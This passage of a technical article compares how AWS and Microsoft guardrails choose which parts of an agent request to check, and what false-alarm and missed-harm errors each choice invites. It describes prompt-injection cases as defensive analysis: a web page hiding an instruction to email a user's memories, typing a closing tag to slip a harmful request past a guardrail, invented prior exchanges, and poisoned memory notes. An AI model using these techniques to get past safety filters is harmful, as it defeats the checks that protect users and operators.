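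Developers can leave gaps without noticing. A guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on its model, so a strict setting on the model offers no protection if the agent's own guardrail is lax. Microsoft's description of the thresholds could also mislead developers. It calls "Low" the "least restrictive" setting, but defines it as flagging content of low severity and above, which makes it the strictest, so someone who chose "High" to be safe would get the filter that flags the least.

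None of the four points covers tool descriptions. A separate Microsoft project, the Agent Governance Toolkit, can include them in a check it runs before each call to the model, according to agentgateway (2026).

### One request under four designs

Suppose a woman asks an assistant, "What time does the city museum close on Sunday?" Her request also contains a memory that she grows bacteria in a laboratory, a hospital database connector whose description lists infections, and the museum's web page. The application has a filter for dangerous biology and a test for hidden instructions. The table compares four ways to choose which parts of the request they check.

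| Design | What is checked | Errors that become more likely | Errors that become less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request | Question, memory, tool description and web page | A block caused by the memory or the connector; a harmful passage lost in a long harmless text | Missing harm that depends on several parts |
| Latest message only | Question | Missing instructions hidden in the web page; missing harm that depends on earlier text | A block caused by the memory, the connector or the page |
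| Tagged parts, here the question and the page | Question and web page | Missing harm in the memory or the tool description, or harm that depends on them | A block caused by the memory or the connector; missing the page's instructions |
| Separate policy for each source | All four, each with its own tests | Missing harm divided among sources; false alarms from the additional tests | A block caused by laboratory or medical words; missing the page's instructions |

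For this question, checking only the latest message gives the right answer unless someone has hidden an instruction in the web page, such as one to email the woman's memories to a stranger. Tagging the page lets the filters check it for such instructions, but the biology filter then checks it too, which could cause a false positive if the museum has an exhibition about the plague.

Separate policies avoid this by using a check suited to each source. The application could run the biology filter on the question, check the web page only for hidden instructions, and compare the tool description with an approved copy. It could also check whether the memory is relevant before attaching it, much as the retrieval-time monitor does.

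Amazon offers a tool for building such policies, InvokeGuardrailChecks, which AWS introduced in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). As AWS's *Concepts* explains, the developer chooses the tests for each call, so an application can check the question for violent content and the web page for hidden instructions. The service only returns scores, and the application decides whether to block anything. The standard tests don't cover dangerous biology, so the developer in this example would have to supply that filter.

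Amazon's guardrails can also check what an agent exchanges with its tools. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), guardrails have been able to evaluate the inputs of every call that passes through an agent's gateway and the outputs of its authorized actions since June 2026. These checks can cover some of the text that a guardrail in Converse skips.

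Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm, as splitting a long input into chunks does. The application can limit the harm from a false alarm by answering without the flagged memory or web page.

Attackers can write their own tool descriptions, so the biology filter can't skip descriptions entirely. It could ignore disease names in them but still flag a request for dangerous instructions.

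### Harm that depends on earlier text

A man might write, "My ex-wife has a restraining order against me," and two messages later ask, "How do I find out where someone has moved?" The first message states a fact, and a clerk delivering court papers might ask the second. Together they suggest that he wants to find his ex-wife, whom a court has told him to leave alone.

A filter that reads only the question has to treat the man and the clerk alike. It can block both, which is unfair to the clerk, or allow both, which may endanger the ex-wife. Better training wouldn't help, because the filter doesn't receive the text that distinguishes the two cases.

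AWS's point that the guardrail may already have checked the earlier turns doesn't solve this. If x₁ and x₂ are the two messages, a system that checks each one separately and blocks when either fails computes

max(f(nothing, x₁), f(nothing, x₂))

Both values are 0, so the system allows the question, although a filter that read the messages together could return f(x₁, x₂) = 1. Separate policies have the same weakness if the restraining order is in a memory and the question is in the message. To catch such cases, an application needs another check that reads the relevant parts together.

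On November 29, 2026, Amazon announced stateful guardrails, a feature that attempts this. According to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), the application supplies its system prompt and the earlier turns, and the service selects the context relevant to the turn it is checking. One check looks for prompt attacks, including those spread over several turns or hidden in tool results. The other looks for security threats, such as a command that could expose passwords. Neither check is described as covering a danger like the one to the ex-wife. Only approved customers in two US regions can use the feature.

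The additional context is also meant to reduce false positives. A programmer who tells a coding agent to "ignore generated files" uses a word common in prompt attacks, but the rest of the session can show that the instruction is ordinary. If the service doesn't select the turn that explains the instruction, however, the check has no more useful information than a filter that reads only the latest message.

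Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a design for checking agents as they run, lets the application select what to check. Microsoft explains that each check is independent, so the application has to pass along any earlier tool calls, approvals or user history that the rule needs. If the application sends only the current tool call, the check covers only that call, even if the rule was written for the whole session.

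### Why the application has to assign the labels

Safely narrowing what a filter checks requires a reliable record of who supplied each piece of text. The text itself can't be used to establish its source, because an attacker can write anything. A web page can contain the sentence "This document comes from a trusted source", and a user can type an invented exchange in which the assistant has already agreed to help. Microsoft lists invented exchanges among the attacks that Prompt Shields detects.

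An application that uses Bedrock's InvokeModel interface can be vulnerable if it always wraps the user's message in the same opening and closing tags. An attacker who knows the tags can type a harmless question, then the closing tag, then a harmful request. The guardrail checks the text up to the closing tag and treats the rest as untagged, but the model reads all of it.

AWS therefore recommends ending the tag's name with a new random string for every request. The string can have up to 20 letters and digits, and even ten lower-case letters and digits allow 36¹⁰ combinations, about 3.7 quadrillion. The attacker can still type a closing tag, but it almost certainly won't match.

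Converse avoids the problem by keeping the label outside the text. The application puts the user's message in a separate field. As long as the software builds the request correctly, the user can't type anything that moves part of the message into another field. This is also safer than telling a guard model to ignore documents.

Microsoft's document markers are fixed and public, so an attacker could put the closing marker in a page to end the document section early. Microsoft tells developers to escape the document first, replacing quotation marks and other special characters with codes. Microsoft says this lets the safety system parse the document correctly, but it should also prevent this attack.

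An accurate label of origin doesn't show that a text is safe. If an assistant reads a hostile web page and saves a note about it, the application may label the note as the user's memory and exempt it from the document test. The note has to keep the web page's label, as in the provenance systems described earlier.

The available labels can also be too coarse. InvokeGuardrailChecks accepts only three message roles (system, user and assistant), and a retrieved page fits none of them. Labelling the page "system" would present a stranger's text as the developer's instructions, while labelling it "user" could make the user look responsible for an attack hidden in the page.

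### No measured comparison in the product documentation

Neither Amazon's nor Microsoft's documentation compares error rates for the same filter under different scopes. AiSeek also notes that the announcement of stateful guardrails gives no figures for false positives or detected attacks. The errors in the four-way table are therefore inferred from how the designs work, and how often they occur in these products is unknown. In the research on long inputs described earlier, cutting the text down to the harmful passage improved detection, but the researchers knew in advance where that passage was, while a developer who narrows the scope has to guess.

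Microsoft says each check adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds. An agent that makes three tool calls, with checks on the user's input, each call, each tool response and the final answer, would run eight checks and take 0.4 to 0.8 seconds longer.

Developers could measure the errors by submitting the same saved requests to InvokeGuardrailChecks with the whole context, with the latest message alone and with selected parts. Because it only returns scores, this wouldn't block any real user. The test set would need harmless questions from accounts with alarming memories, which on their own would favor checking only the latest message. It would also need harmful questions that depend on an earlier turn, which on their own would favor checking the whole context.
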